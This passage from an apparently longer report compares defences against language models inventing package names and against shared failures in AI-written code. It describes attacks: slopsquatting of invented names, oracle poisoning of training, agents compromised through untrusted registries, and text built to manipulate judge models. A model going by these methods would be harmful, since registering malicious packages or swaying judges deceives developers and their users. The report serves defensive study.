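#### Results for the other defences

The table compares all the methods in the study. The Python figures pool every package named, so models that name many packages count for more. The last column is the average across the 32 combinations of model and language.

| Method | How it works | Invented names, Python | Invented names, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Draws tokens at a temperature of 1 | 24.7% | 29.7% |
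| Greedy decoding | Always takes the most likely token | 19.3% | 25.6% |
| Self-Refine | Has the model review and correct its own answer | 19.0% | 25.6% |
| Nudging | Takes tokens from another model when the first is unsure | 21.3% | 26.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model rates more highly than a weaker one does | 26.7% | 29.8% |
| DoLa | Favours tokens that gain probability in the network's later layers | 32.3% | 38.0% |
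| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Applies a version of DoLa to selected tokens | 27.6% | 33.8% |
| Retrieval | Adds information from the package registry to the prompt | 11.5% | 18.1% |

Retrieval worked best overall, but in JavaScript it made results worse for seven of the eight models, and the average share of invented names rose from 23.4% to 36.1%. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with how they retrieved the JavaScript packages. They consider greedy decoding the best compromise, on average, between avoiding invented names and recommending useful packages.

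Greedy decoding made little difference when the prompt told the model to use a nonexistent package. Retrieval or Self-Refine gave the lowest rate of invented names in 29 of the 32 combinations. For one Gemma model working in Python, retrieval cut that rate from 77.2% to 11.4%. The models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters and made errors at much higher rates than the larger models Churilov tested.

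### Does deliberate variety make failures independent?

Engineers tried to protect systems through variety long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input, and the vote will remove most errors.

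Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, required each program to pass 200 tests, and then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

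The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The students had often made the same subtle mistakes in geometry, such as overlooking one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may catch unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

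Knight and Leveson also warn that the result comes from a single application and does not mean that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

#### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The researchers combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent.

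That excess is smaller than the one in the students' programs, but it doesn't mean that the agents' failures were more independent, because one poor program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for about three quarters of the expected joint failures. Within each programming language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as expected. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same error of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

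Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote across all possible groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting the poor program, which caused over half of all failures. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have produced, but only 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Asking for unconventional solutions barely changed which tests the programs failed. No combination beat the best single model, a result similar to the one for voting on the Colombian law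 questions.

Programs can also fail in different ways for the same reason. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same flaw of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. A measure of diversity based on failed tests would therefore overstate how varied the mistakes were.

These studies calculate the expected number of joint failures as if all tests were equally difficult, so hard inputs may explain some of the failures above that number. Joint failures still make the vote less reliable, whatever their cause.

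### Checking the answer instead

More varied answers make it harder for an attacker to learn about an error beforehand, but they don't weaken the other two conditions for exploiting it. Direct checks can remove a condition entirely when they work.

| Check | Condition it removes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Looking a package up in a trusted list | The victim acts without checking | The list contains the attacker's package |
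| Calling a random generator for a secret | The attacker can learn the output beforehand | The model writes the secret itself, or the generator is weak |
| Consulting a source | The victim acts without checking | The source repeats the error, or the attacker has altered it |
| Asking a model from another family | The victim acts without checking | Both models make the same mistake |
| Reserving risky names in a registry | The attacker can place something where the error leads | The registry misses some of the names |

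A random generator is the clearest improvement on varying the model's own output, because it makes every possible password equally likely even if the model is more likely to produce some than others. The difficulty is getting the model to use the generator, as Irregular's tests of coding agents showed.

A trusted list has to contain approved packages, because checking only that a package exists in the registry fails once an attacker has registered the name, as *Names Can Hurt* (2026) also notes. Another option is to check a package's download numbers and maintainers, though this could also reject legitimate new packages.

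The timing of the check matters too. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) recommends a fixed check in the software around the model, before any installation code runs. In its tests, the same model detected an attack through an untrusted registry far more often when that software paused before running a command. Its proposed rules block unknown sources until the user confirms them, but allow packages from the official Python registry and warn about known vulnerabilities. A new slopsquatted package could pass those rules because it would come from the official registry and have no known vulnerabilities yet.

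Registries can make it harder for attackers to publish malicious packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) includes a May 2026 reply from ClawHub, a marketplace for AI agents' add-ons, which said it scans uploads and blocks downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub said it was also considering reserving names that models are likely to get wrong.

Attackers can also corrupt training that teaches a model to stop inventing package names by treating every registered name as real. Churilov notes that if an attacker has already registered an invented name, the malicious package counts as a correct answer in this training. This is known as oracle poisoning, and it would affect few names at present because people have registered few of the invented ones.

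Checking a source can fail in a similar way if the source repeats the model's mistake. The invented install command that spread to 237 code repositories would have looked well supported to anyone who searched for it. A useful source has to be independent of the mistake. One example is the official documentation of the project that supposedly publishes the package.

Asking a second model is easy to automate. Tan and colleagues found that a second model's hidden states helped detect errors that the first model always repeated. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested committees of judge models against text written to manipulate their verdicts. The attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. Gemma was the most vulnerable open model in the test, so some of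 the improvement may come from adding stronger models. The theorem behind such committees assumes that members err independently and are each right more than half the time. Package names are harder to check this way because models from different developers invent many of the same ones.
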